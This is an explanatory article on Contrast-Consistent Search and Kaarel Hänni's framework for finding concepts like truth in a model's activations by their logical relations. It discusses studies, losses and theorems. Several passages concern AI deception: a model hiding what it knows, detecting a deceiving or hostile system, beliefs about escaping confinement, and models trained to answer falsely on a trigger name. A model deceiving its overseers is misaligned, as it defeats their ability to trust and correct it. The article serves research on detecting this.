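# Searching for a Model's Concepts by Their Shape: Kaarel Hänni and Colleagues on Contrast-Consistent Search

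## How Contrast-Consistent Search looks for beliefs without labels

On 23 February 2023 Kaarel Hänni published *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*, a theoretical framework for locating a concept, such as truth or utility, inside a trained machine-learning model. Hänni wrote it on behalf of a team of six, four of whom were then in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers. The proposal is to write down the relations a concept satisfies, then search the model's internal computations for something that satisfies the same relations. Hänni suggested many experiments but noted that "none of these experiments have been run yet" and that the framework might lead to nothing in practice.

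The team had one worked example to generalize from, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had introduced two months earlier in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS tries to read from inside a language model (a program trained to predict text) whether the model represents a statement as true, without being given the right answers.

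### Why labels are a problem

A language model can output a falsehood even when its internal computations carry the information that the statement is false. Burns and colleagues trace this to training. A model that learns to imitate human text also learns to repeat common misconceptions. A chatbot whose developers reward engagement may learn to write compelling falsehoods. Rewarding answers that look true helps only as far as human raters can check them. Because the problem comes from what training rewards, not from the model's abilities, they doubt that larger models alone will fix it. The problem was still current in 2026, when *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, cited experiments in which models copied human errors or became more convincing to people without becoming more accurate.

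Vikrant Varma discussed whether developers could simply ask a model what it knows in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk on work at DeepMind. He said developers train models for performance without fully understanding how the models achieve it, so they want another way to tell whether a model's answers about itself are any good.

Hänni lists three uses for direct access to a model's beliefs. Developers could check whether and how a model is deceiving them. They could look for specific alarming beliefs, such as the belief that few humans would be alive in a century if the model escaped its confinement. The most ambitious use is to ask a possibly hostile superhuman system research questions and read the answers from its internals, regardless of its output.

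The usual way to read information from a model's internals is to train a probe. As a model processes a text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small function, usually linear, that predicts some property of the text from these activations. Training one normally requires labeled examples, which for truth are statements that people have already marked as true or false.

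People can't always label examples accurately. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a gender-prediction task on which human labels were only 60% accurate on the test set, while pretrained models did much better than humans. Training a probe on labels like those would limit its accuracy.

A worse difficulty arises even when every label is correct. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate it with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by choosing among complicated sequences of actions. Its core is a predictor, which takes a sequence of actions and outputs the video that the vault's camera would then show. Some sequences tamper with the camera, so that the video still shows the diamond after it is gone. To predict that video accurately, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. The people watching want to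 know about the tampering, so they add a reporter, a second component that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. They train it on simple scenes where they are sure what happened.

Two different reporters would pass that training. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The other, the human simulator, gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. The two give identical answers on scenes that people understand, so the labels cannot favour the translator. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistake. The difference shows only in hard cases, such as a well-hidden theft, where it matters most. Training the translator rather than the simulator is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues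 demand a training strategy that survives every counterexample they can think of, while Burns and colleagues treat the problem as empirical and hold that some progress is already possible with existing models.

### The algorithm

Instead of labels, CCS uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For example, it turns the question "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, the question followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and the question followed by "No" (x⁻). Exactly one of the two is right, and nobody has to label which. Burns and colleagues call this a contrast pair. The answers can be any two that are mutually exclusive, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review.

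The model processes both texts, and the researchers record its activations at the last token (the final word or word fragment), by default in the last layer. This gives two vectors, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

These vectors differ in two conspicuous ways. One of them comes from a true text and the other from a false one, which is the difference CCS is after. But one also comes from a text ending in "Yes" and the other from a text ending in "No", and Hänni points out in a footnote how badly that can mislead the search. A probe that outputs 1 for every "Yes" text and 0 for every "No" text is perfectly consistent and perfectly confident, and it has learned nothing about cats. CCS therefore normalizes. It averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average, μ⁺, from each of them, and it does the same for the "No" texts with their own average,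 μ⁻:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Both groups now centre on zero and no longer form two separate clusters. The hope is that most of the remaining difference between the members of a pair comes from which one is true.

The probe takes a weighted sum of the normalized activations and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

The weights θ pick out a direction in the space of activations, b is an offset, and σ is the sigmoid function. CCS reads p(x) as the probability that text x is true. Training consists of finding the θ and b that make the sum of two penalties, averaged over all contrast pairs, as small as possible:

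consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, and the confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is zero. After training, CCS predicts an answer by averaging its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))], and comparing the average with 0.5.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Averaged prediction of "Yes" |
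|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

With 0.9 and 0.2 the probe is slightly inconsistent, since the values sum to 1.1, and fairly confident. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text has no consistency loss, so without the confidence loss it would be an optimal solution, even though it can't distinguish true texts from false ones. The confidence loss adds a penalty of 0.25 per pair for this probe. The confidence loss alone would also be inadequate, because a probe could output 0 for both texts in every pair and have no loss.

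The confidence loss goes further than logic requires. In an earlier request for comments, *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, Hänni, Laurito and colleagues observed that no rule forces probabilities towards 0 or 1. "My next coin toss will land heads" and its negation should each get 0.5, but CCS penalizes that answer. They suggested dropping the confidence loss and using two propositions at a time. The probabilities of the four combinations (both true, only the first, only the second, neither) must sum to one, but a probe that always outputs 0.5 would give a sum of two.

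The table's last row swaps the two probabilities in the first row. The losses are the same, but the prediction is the opposite. So CCS can sort statements into two groups, but its loss doesn't determine which group is the true one. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and kept the more accurate one. This uses labels, though only to make one binary choice per test set. It also guarantees a score of at least 50%, because the accuracies of the two readings sum to 100%. In an appendix, they describe a way to choose without labels. Suppose CCS puts "cats are mammals" and "cats are reptiles" in opposite groups. The claim that cats are both must then be false, so whichever group it lands in is the false one. This works only if the model can handle "and", and they did not use it for the results they reported. When Canavan and colleagues tested CCS in 2026,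 they also used measured performance to choose between the readings.

### What Burns and colleagues found in 2022

They tested six models of the time on ten datasets, which covered the sentiment of reviews, the topic of articles, whether one text implies another, story endings, yes-no questions and physical common sense. From each dataset they drew 1,000 examples (500 for the smallest), with equal numbers of each answer, and trained on 60% of them. They phrased each task in about nine ways.

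They mainly compared Contrast-Consistent Search with zero-shot answering, which takes whichever answer the model assigns the higher probability. They calibrated this baseline by shifting the threshold until each answer came up half the time, which raised its average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. They used logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe with access to the labels, as a ceiling. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

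| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The average gain of four points is modest. It closes about a quarter of the gap to the probe trained with labels, and much of it comes from T5. But it was not obvious beforehand that unlabelled activations would yield much. CCS's accuracy also varied less with wording, with a standard deviation across phrasings of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

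The probes also transferred between tasks. One trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly above the figure for probes trained and tested on the same data. This counts against the suspicion that CCS merely picks up quirks of each dataset.

The experiment most relevant to separating a model's beliefs from its statements used misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put absurdly wrong answers before each question, hoping that the model would imitate them. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seems to have read what the model knew while the model output something else. However, the researchers caution that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so the odd format may have confused the model without tempting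 it to imitate falsehoods. CCS was also less robust when they took activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, which writes the output, instead of its encoder, which reads the input. With decoder activations, the misleading prefix lowered CCS accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%.

They also tested a method that uses neither the consistency loss nor the confidence loss. They took the difference between the two normalized activation vectors of each pair and used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the direction along which these differences vary most. That direction alone gave 70.1% accuracy, about one point below CCS. They concluded that truth is a salient feature, one that stands out strongly in the activations. Because the gap is so small, it may also be that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's accuracy and the loss for rather little.

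CCS can work only if the model can judge whether a text is true and does so while processing it. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear when both conditions hold. They did not test CCS on a model that was actively lying because they knew of no suitable setup.

### The wager on few truth-like features

None of these tests separates a model's beliefs from its predictions of what people would say, because people knew the answers to every question. Collin Burns acknowledged this in a companion post for alignment researchers, and guessed that the language models of 2022 might represent only the human view. The post is mostly about future models with more knowledge than people have. Burns expected that such a model would represent the truth of a statement in much the same simple way, but that it would still represent human opinion, and that both features would satisfy the constraints of CCS.

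Burns guessed that a model would have few other truth-like features. For an arbitrary question, it helps a text predictor to keep track of whether an answer is true and whether a person would think so, but it hardly helps to track whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless the prompt mentions him. If a model consistently represents only a handful of truth-like features, researchers could list them all by running the search repeatedly, each time looking for a feature uncorrelated with those already found. Burns thought that picking the right one from the list would then take one to three more bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and that even needing ten bits, for 1,024 candidates, would make little difference.

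The extra bits don't have to come from human labels either. On questions no person can answer, a feature for human opinion should be around 0.5, while a feature for the model's own belief should still be close to 0 or 1.

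## The framework: from a concept's relations to a search inside the model

Burns proposed that a few constraints could pick truth out of everything a language model represents. If so, a few constraints might also pick out other concepts, such as how good a chess position is or which of two outcomes an agent prefers. Hänni's framework turns this idea into a general method.

Hänni was the theorist of NotodAI Research, a group in John Wentworth's track of the winter 2022 SERI MATS cohort. Walter Laurito and Kay Kozaronek ran the group's experiments, and Georgios Kaklamanos wrote up its work. The other two members, June Ku and Alex Mennen, were outside collaborators who contributed a large share of the ideas.

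### Ramsification

The recipe resembles Ramsification, a philosophical method for defining a theory's unexplained terms. Hänni borrows a toy theory from Wikipedia in which electrons have charge, things with charge tickle you, and electrons cause lightning. The theory leaves "electron" and "charge" undefined, and Ramsification gives both words whatever meanings make the three statements true in as many cases as possible. The fit doesn't have to be perfect, so a theory with some mistakes can still define its terms.

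Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) follows the same pattern. Its theory has one unexplained term, truth, and two statements about it. The first is that a proposition's truth value is one minus that of its negation, and the second is that one of these two values is close to zero. CCS looks inside the model for something that satisfies both statements.

Hänni sees two difficulties with Ramsification. It's unclear what set of meanings one may choose from, or even in what language to specify them. There are also probably convoluted meanings that fit the statements very well but aren't the natural ones. For truth, one can easily construct such meanings by tossing a coin for every proposition. On heads, the proposition gets 1 and its negation gets 0, and on tails the reverse. The result satisfies both statements perfectly but has nothing to do with truth.

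His remedy is to search only the features that a trained model has learned, which form a definite set of candidates. Because the model learned them to do something useful, Hänni expects many of them to be reasonable abstractions, and coin-toss assignments shouldn't be among them. A language model is the obvious place to search for the concept of truth.

### Features, concepts and losses

Let X be the set of inputs to the model, and let g be the function that takes an input to the resulting activations. A feature is a function f from X to some set of values Y_f, and it must be simple to compute from the activations:

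f = h∘g, where h is a simple function

In an image classifier, one feature might be 1 if the picture contains a snout and 0 otherwise. Another might be the horizontal position of the main object, and a third might be the direction of gravity relative to the picture. If each feature is a direction in activation space, h is the projection onto that direction.

Hänni says this definition is incomplete because a feature should also be one of the natural units in which the model computes, and something simple to read off may not be one. Nobody had a method for listing a model's real features, so in practice one searches a larger set of candidates, which he calls prefeatures. The set has to be smooth so that gradient descent can move through it in small steps. For CCS, the prefeatures are all the probes its formula allows, one for every choice of the weights θ and the offset b.

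This weakens the remedy considerably. If there are many more activations than contrast pairs, a linear function can fit almost any split of the pairs, even a random one. Hänni suggests penalizing complicated prefeatures, for example by the size of their weights, but that only makes contrived candidates less likely.

A concept is also a function, c: X → Y_c. For truth, Y_c is the range from 0 to 1. The person searching may have no way to compute c, which is why they're looking for it in the model. Given a set of concepts C and a set of features F, they look for the embedding e: C → F that minimizes a loss L. The embedding assigns each concept c a feature f_c = e(c), and L is designed to be exceptionally low when the features take the values that the concepts have.

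To design the loss, one lists properties that the concepts satisfy. Many of these are what Hänni calls contrastive properties, equations between a concept's values on several related inputs. A contrastive property p has three parts:

- an index set I_p, which names the positions in each group of related inputs. For negation consistency these are "positive" and "negative".
- a finite set T_p of such groups, called contrast tuples. One might be "Dolphins are birds" and "Dolphins are not birds".
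- an equation E_p that the values on every tuple should satisfy, here v_negative = 1 − v_positive.

One then rearranges the equation so that one side is zero and squares the other side. For negation consistency, the penalty on a single pair is (1 − f(Q) − f(¬Q))², where ¬Q is the negation of Q. Adding up the penalties over all the tuples gives the loss L_p for that property. Some properties don't take the form of an equation. To require that a feature be far from constant, for instance, one can use minus its variance over a sample of inputs. The total loss is a weighted sum:

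L = Σ λ_p L_p

where the weights λ_p set the importance of each property.

CCS is the case with two equally weighted properties. Negation consistency gives its consistency loss, and the equation min{f(Q), f(¬Q)} = 0 gives its confidence loss. Supervised probing also fits the framework. Each labeled example is a separate property with one tuple, containing only the input x, and the equation f(x) = y, where y is the label. Summing the squared errors gives ordinary least squares.

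So a probe trained on 600 labels uses 600 properties, while CCS uses two, however many pairs it trains on. Hänni takes the number of properties as a rough measure of how much information the searcher has to supply. If two short statements are enough to find a concept, the concept must be very natural for the model. Finding a concept with many labels is much weaker evidence that it is natural, because the labels supply most of the information that specifies it.

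The argument is reasonable, but the count of properties leaves out much of what the searcher supplies. The choice of prefeatures, the wording of the contrast pairs and the normalization all affect what the search finds, and none of them counts as a property. Burns and colleagues found a small gap between CCS and a method without its losses, which is a reason to think these choices matter a great deal.

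The last step of the recipe is to check whether anything else, at least as natural to the model, satisfies the same list of properties. If so, the searcher adds a property that this rival violates.

### More constraints from logic and probability

CCS uses only one rule of logic, the one for negation. Hänni's "complete edition" would use them all. Suppose every sentence of a formal theory gets the value 0 or 1. The assignment is coherent if, in some possible situation, exactly the sentences with value 1 are true. Equivalently, each sentence has the opposite value to its negation, every axiom has the value 1, and whenever the premises of an inference rule have the value 1, so does the conclusion. One can check these conditions on a finite list of examples and turn each into a penalty.

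Take modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer Q from P and "if P then Q". It rules out the case in which P and P→Q are true and Q is false, which gives the equation

min{f(P), f(P→Q), 1 − f(Q)} = 0

This equation is correct when the values are exactly 0 or 1. For values in between, Hänni could think of several possible equations and saw no principled way to choose. The one above gives odd results if the values are probabilities. If P and P→Q each have probability 0.9, Q can consistently have probability 0.8, but the minimum is then 0.2 instead of zero, so the probe incurs a penalty.

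The probabilistic version avoids this by using the rules of probability directly. An assignment is coherent if it comes from a probability distribution over possible situations. When every probability is 0 or 1, this condition reduces to the logical version.

Hänni and colleagues had already proposed constraints like these in their request for comments, as a way to avoid using the confidence loss. The table compares their proposals with the properties described above.

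| Property | Inputs in each tuple | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation consistency | Q, ¬Q | f(Q) + f(¬Q) = 1 |
| Confidence | Q, ¬Q | min{f(Q), f(¬Q)} = 0 |
| A known label | x | f(x) = y |
| Modus ponens | P, P→Q, Q | min{f(P), f(P→Q), 1 − f(Q)} = 0 |
| Four combinations | P∧Q, P∧¬Q, ¬P∧Q, ¬P∧¬Q | the four values sum to 1 |
| Splitting a proposition | P, P∧Q, P∧¬Q | f(P) = f(P∧Q) + f(P∧¬Q) |

Here ∧ means "and". The team also suggested applying the splitting rule to ¬P. Adding the two equations gives the four-combination rule if P and ¬P sum to one.

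These rules exclude a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, but they allow one that outputs 0.5 for every simple sentence and 0.25 for every sentence of the form "P and Q". That probe satisfies negation consistency, the four-combination rule and the splitting rule exactly, but it detects only whether the sentence contains "and". Normalizing simple and compound sentences separately might remove this solution. It would also remove some real information, because compound sentences are true less often, with exactly one of the four combinations being true. One person who replied to the request for comments first doubted that "and" and "or" would be enough to replace the confidence loss, then decided the idea had a reasonable chance of working.

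Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*. They had a model write several solutions to each question and trained a small neural network on its activations, without labels, to judge which solutions were correct. Besides negation consistency, they used two constraints: solutions with the same final answer should get the same probability, and the probabilities of the different answers should sum to one. With the sum-to-one penalty alone, the probabilities of the different answers drifted towards being equal. The researchers therefore still needed a form of confidence loss, and added a penalty on entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread.

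The constraints did help. On grade-school maths problems with Mistral 7B, the answer from the highest-scoring solution was right 50.4% of the time. This fell to 34.8% without negation consistency, 38.1% without the constraints across answers, and 44.2% without the same-answer constraint. Taking the most common answer, with no probe, was right 43.8% of the time. Across all the models and datasets, however, the highest-scoring solution was on average no better than the most common answer. The probe beat the most common answer, by 3.3 points, only when Wang and colleagues added up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, which also takes into account how common each answer is.

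### Whether models can handle "and" and "or"

The person who had wavered about the confidence loss also worried that the models of the time might handle "and" and "or" too poorly for a linear probe to be accurate on sentences containing them. In *CCS on compound sentences*, Karpov (2024) tested CCS on pairs of answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which people often get wrong because of misconceptions. On Llama 3 70B, CCS was about 76% accurate on single answers, 75% on answers joined by "and", and 60% on answers joined by "or". On the "or" sentences, CCS did only slightly better than randomly chosen probes, which scored 55%.

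Probes trained with labels were about 97% accurate on all three kinds. This makes it less likely that the model can't process "or", although a labeled probe may also use other cues in the dataset. Another reply to the request for comments had suggested this comparison as a test: if labels don't help, the probe can't find the model's encoding of truth, and if they do, the unlabeled search needs stronger constraints. By that test, CCS needed stronger constraints for "or".

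Karpov suggested two, but only as future work. One would require the probability of "A and B" to equal the probability of A times the probability of B. This holds only if A and B are independent, and two answers to the same question often aren't. The four-combination rule doesn't assume independence.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on simple factual statements also worked on sentences with "and" and on sentences with "or", but they worked better on those with "and". In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky and colleagues (2023) used "and" to make CCS fully unsupervised.

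Natural language is also a problem because the logical relation between sentences can be ambiguous. In Hänni's example, one sentence asks the reader to suppose that France's present king is bald, and the next concludes that he has no hair. A model might treat the pair as an implication, a conjunction or a claim made on a condition, and each follows different rules. Hänni suggests starting with a narrow set of sentences, such as "and" and "or" statements about whether the height of a famous building lies between two values.

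### Paraphrases and labels

Two proposals in the request for comments don't depend on "and" or "or". One is to require the probe to give the same value to different wordings of a question, and the other is to add some labeled examples. The research group EleutherAI tried both in a project it began in spring 2023. Its method, VINC-S, looks for the direction in activation space that does best on a weighted sum of four criteria: high variance, agreement between paraphrases, negation consistency and separation of labeled examples. This is very close to Hänni's weighted sum of losses, and it let the researchers vary each weight to see which criteria mattered.

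They used models trained to answer truthfully when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on harder ones with "Bob". The score was the probability that a probe rates a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. Averaged over all layers, the best settings scored 0.648. A simple probe based only on labels scored 0.63, and one that gave equal weight to variance and negation consistency scored 0.611.

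Agreement between paraphrases may have helped slightly, and negation consistency made the results worse. All of these effects are small, and the activations the researchers probed were unlike those the models had produced during their special training. Still, the results give little support to the hope that adding more properties of truth will steadily improve the search. EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

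Several people who replied to the request for comments were less interested in new constraints than in what CCS was measuring. One said the first thing to check was whether it measured truth or something that happened to correlate with truth in the datasets. Another said a probe might detect how likely a completion is, because correct answers are more common than wrong ones in ordinary text. They suggested testing this with a phrase such as "Take me out to the ball ___", which is easy to complete from memory but isn't true or false.

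### The value of a game position

For concepts other than truth, Hänni first considers how a game-playing agent might represent the value of a position, meaning the reward it expects from there. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a position worth 0.4 to one player is worth −0.4 to the other. One can therefore look inside the agent for a feature that lies between −1 and 1, changes sign when the position is viewed from the other player's side, and varies across positions. A few positions can also be labeled directly, because a position one move from victory has a known value.

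These constraints don't fix the scale. If v is the true value, v³ also changes sign with the point of view and equals 1 for a won position, but it turns a value of 0.5 into 0.125. In general, t(v) satisfies the constraints for any function t with t(−v) = −t(v) and t(1) = 1. A function that pushes values towards the extremes may get a lower loss than the true value.

Hänni points out that CCS has the same problem. If a probe outputs 0.7 and 0.3 for a pair, changing these to 0.95 and 0.05 keeps the sum at one and reduces the confidence loss. The output of CCS therefore doesn't reliably measure the model's confidence. For games, one can check the feature's values by collecting positions that it scores between −0.2 and −0.1 and testing whether the average result from those positions is close to −0.15.

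### Search over moves

An agent might choose its moves by considering several options, estimating the value of each and taking the best. If so, its internal values should satisfy

value now = max(value of option 1, value of option 2, …)

Hänni proposed looking inside an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game, for features related in this way. Finding them would be evidence that the agent searches over moves, and might let researchers redirect the search towards a different goal. He notes that some processes one could reasonably call search don't work like this.

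The equation is easy to satisfy by accident. If the same feature is used for both "value now" and "value of option 1", and the features for the other options are always lower, the equation holds no matter which feature was chosen. A serious test would have to require that each option is sometimes the best. Applying the same increasing function to every value also preserves the equation, so at most it determines how the agent ranks its options.

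### Preferences over lotteries

The proposal for preferences uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which an agent's choices between gambles amount to maximizing expected utility. Hänni imagines a model that can consider pairs of lotteries, and looks for a feature f(L, M) that is −1 if the model prefers L and 1 if it prefers M. Each axiom becomes a part of the loss:

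- Completeness: f(L, M) and f(M, L) must be −1 and 1 in some order.
- Transitivity: if the model prefers M to L and N to M, it must prefer N to L. This takes the same form as modus ponens.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options must not change the preference. The loss is −f(L, M) · f(pL + (1−p)N, pM + (1−p)N), which is lowest when the two preferences agree.
- Continuity: if the model prefers M to L and N to M, then a tiny chance of N must not make L better than M, and a tiny chance of L must not make N worse than M. Hänni sets the tiny chance at one in 100,000.

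He concedes that one in 100,000 will sometimes be too large. Someone might prefer two dollars to one but refuse a one in 100,000 chance of death for the extra dollar.

The larger problem is that the expectation of any quantity satisfies these axioms. If the lotteries are over holidays, for example, a feature that compares them by expected temperature is complete, transitive, independent and continuous, whether or not temperature affects the model's preferences. Hänni suggests that prompting or further training might make the model's preferences stand out more, but the search would then rely on their salience, because the axioms can't distinguish them from other expected quantities.

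He also lists several less developed ideas. If a picture is rotated, a vision model's representation of direction should rotate by the same angle. In a model that simulates physics, a conserved quantity such as energy should stay constant over time but differ between simulations. An unsupervised search might recover the syntax trees that linguists use. There seems to be no published test of the proposals for game values, search over moves or lotteries.

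### Ranking, a relative that researchers have tested

The closest thing to a test outside truth is a method for rankings. Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, adapted CCS to tasks such as ordering countries by size. They gave the model one sentence per country, of the form "The size of Canada is" followed by a blank, and trained a linear probe to turn the activations at the blank into a score. One of their losses, for two items with scores s_A and s_B and a chosen margin m, is

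min{max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m)}

Across six datasets, the probes ranked items better than prompting did for two small models, DeBERTa (100 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). For the much larger MPT-7B, the probes did at least as well as prompting. Like CCS, the method can't tell which end of the scale is which, so Stoehr and colleagues counted a ranking and its reverse as the same.

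The results show that a search without labels can find something useful besides truth, but very little in the loss is specific to ranking by size. The loss simplifies to max(0, m − |s_A − s_B|), which is zero whenever the two scores are at least m apart. Any feature that spreads the countries out would satisfy it, including population or position in the alphabet. The version that worked best compares the distances between three items and requires only that these distances differ. The search finds size because the prompt contains the word "size", which presumably makes size the main way the activations differ.

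## Why consistency does not single out a model's own beliefs

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) may have the same problem with belief that the ranking probes had with size: other features can satisfy its loss equally well. The argument runs as follows:

1. If a model has beliefs, they roughly satisfy the constraints of the search.
2. Other features satisfy the constraints too.
3. Some of those features are as natural to the model as its beliefs.
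4. So the search can't tell whether it has found the model's beliefs or one of the other features.

Most of the dispute is about whether the other consistent features are natural. If they were all contrived, a search that favored natural features would still find the model's beliefs.

Hänni wrote that a search has a chance only if its target is "roughly the most natural thing satisfying the relations you gave", so anything else at least as natural must violate one of the relations. He conceded that neither his tests for preferences nor the CCS loss meets this condition. When the target is truth, the most important rival is the beliefs of an agent that the model is simulating, such as a particular person, the scientific consensus, or an imagined AI system with good intentions. In their earlier request for comments, Hänni and colleagues worried that CCS might recover these beliefs instead.

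### A perfect loss for any labelling

The general theorem came ten months after Hänni's post. In December 2023 Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google published the paper behind Varma's talk, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. Their Theorem 1 concerns an arbitrary function h that assigns 0 or 1 to every question q. For any such h, there is a probe with a CCS loss of zero whose averaged predictions are exactly h:

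p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The proof substitutes these values into the loss. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss, min{h, 1 − h}², is also zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. The averaged prediction is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h.

For example, let h be 1 if the question begins with "Is" and 0 if it begins with "Are".

| Question | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Prediction | Correct answer |
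|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Is gold a metal? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Are spiders insects? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

The probe has a perfect loss and gets half the answers right, which is no better than guessing.

Theorem 2 extends this to probes with an imperfect loss. Given any probe p and any labelling g of the questions, we can subtract both of the probe's values from one wherever its prediction disagrees with g. The new probe predicts g everywhere and has the same loss as the old one. For example, values of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss is still 0.01, but the averaged prediction goes from 0.85 to 0.15.

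The original confidence loss would change here, from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards values near 0 but not values near 1. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a flaw. For instance, it makes 0.4 the best constant output for a probe, instead of 0.5. They prove the theorem for a corrected version, min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}², which is 0.01 for both pairs. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction, because swapping the values 0.9 and 0.2 also reverses the prediction and leaves the original loss unchanged.

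The theorems hold because the CCS loss averages a separate penalty for each contrast pair, and no penalty connects one question with another. CCS doesn't determine which of its two groups of statements is the true one, and by Theorem 2 the loss leaves the same choice open for each question separately, so with 600 questions, 2⁶⁰⁰ different labellings can have the same loss. Only the form of the probe connects the questions, because a single set of weights has to work for all of them.

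### What the theorems leave open

Farquhar and colleagues state that they prove only that these probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. For example, the "Is" and "Are" probe has to give opposite values to the two texts in each pair. A linear probe can do this only if the activations contain a direction for the combination of the question's first word and the answer that follows. Truth also depends on a combination, but it is obvious why a language model would compute whether the answer given matches the right answer.

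This gives CCS only limited protection, because a linear probe can fit almost any labelling when there are few training pairs. The probe CCS learns then depends on the inductive biases of the search, meaning whatever makes training favour one solution over another. Farquhar and colleagues say that these biases could depend on the prompt, the optimization algorithm or the choice of model, and that there is no robust argument that they favour knowledge.

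So the theorems refute one justification for CCS, that a feature with a low loss is probably knowledge because few other features could have a low loss. They don't refute Hänni's narrower bet that the model's learned features, rather than the loss, exclude contrived labellings. Refuting that bet would require another low-loss feature that the model has learned and that is as natural to it as its beliefs.

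There is, however, a gap between his condition and what the search does. His condition is about what is natural for the model, while CCS favours what is salient in the dataset. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, a paper that Hänni co-authored, show why. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two normalized activation vectors along some direction. Normalization makes X and Y average zero, so the variance of their difference is

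Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which allows the probe to be confident. The last term increases the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which is what consistency requires. A direction with a large variance therefore tends to have a low CCS loss. But the variance depends on which texts the searcher has chosen. A feature could be central to the model's computations and hardly vary in a dataset of film reviews.

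### What more rules of logic would exclude

When a rival satisfies all the constraints, Hänni's method is to add one that it violates. Two small examples, not taken from the papers discussed here, show how much this can accomplish.

The first uses a symmetric rescaling of the model's probabilities:

t(p) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

The rescaling turns 0.8 into 0.94 and 0.2 into 0.06. The new values still sum to one, so negation consistency can't detect the distortion. In this case, the extra rule that the probabilities of the four combinations must sum to one does detect it, as Hänni hoped. For two tosses of a fair coin, each combination of results has probability 0.25. The rescaling turns each 0.25 into 0.1, so the four values sum to 0.4.

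Now take two unrelated statements, A and B, and the compound "A and B". If every value has to be 0 or 1, negation consistency fixes the value of each negation but leaves A, B and "A and B" free, which allows 2³ = 8 assignments. The rule for "and" removes the four in which the compound doesn't match its parts. The remaining four are:

| A: the Earth orbits the Sun | B: species change over time | A and B |
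|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | false |
| false | false | false |

The first row is correct, but the others are also coherent, and people have believed some of them. Adding more rules of logic won't eliminate them. For n unrelated statements and all their compounds, a complete set of rules still allows 2ⁿ assignments, one for each combination of true and false among the simple statements. The rules exclude only inconsistent beliefs, so a model's representation of a consistent but mistaken person's beliefs satisfies all of them.

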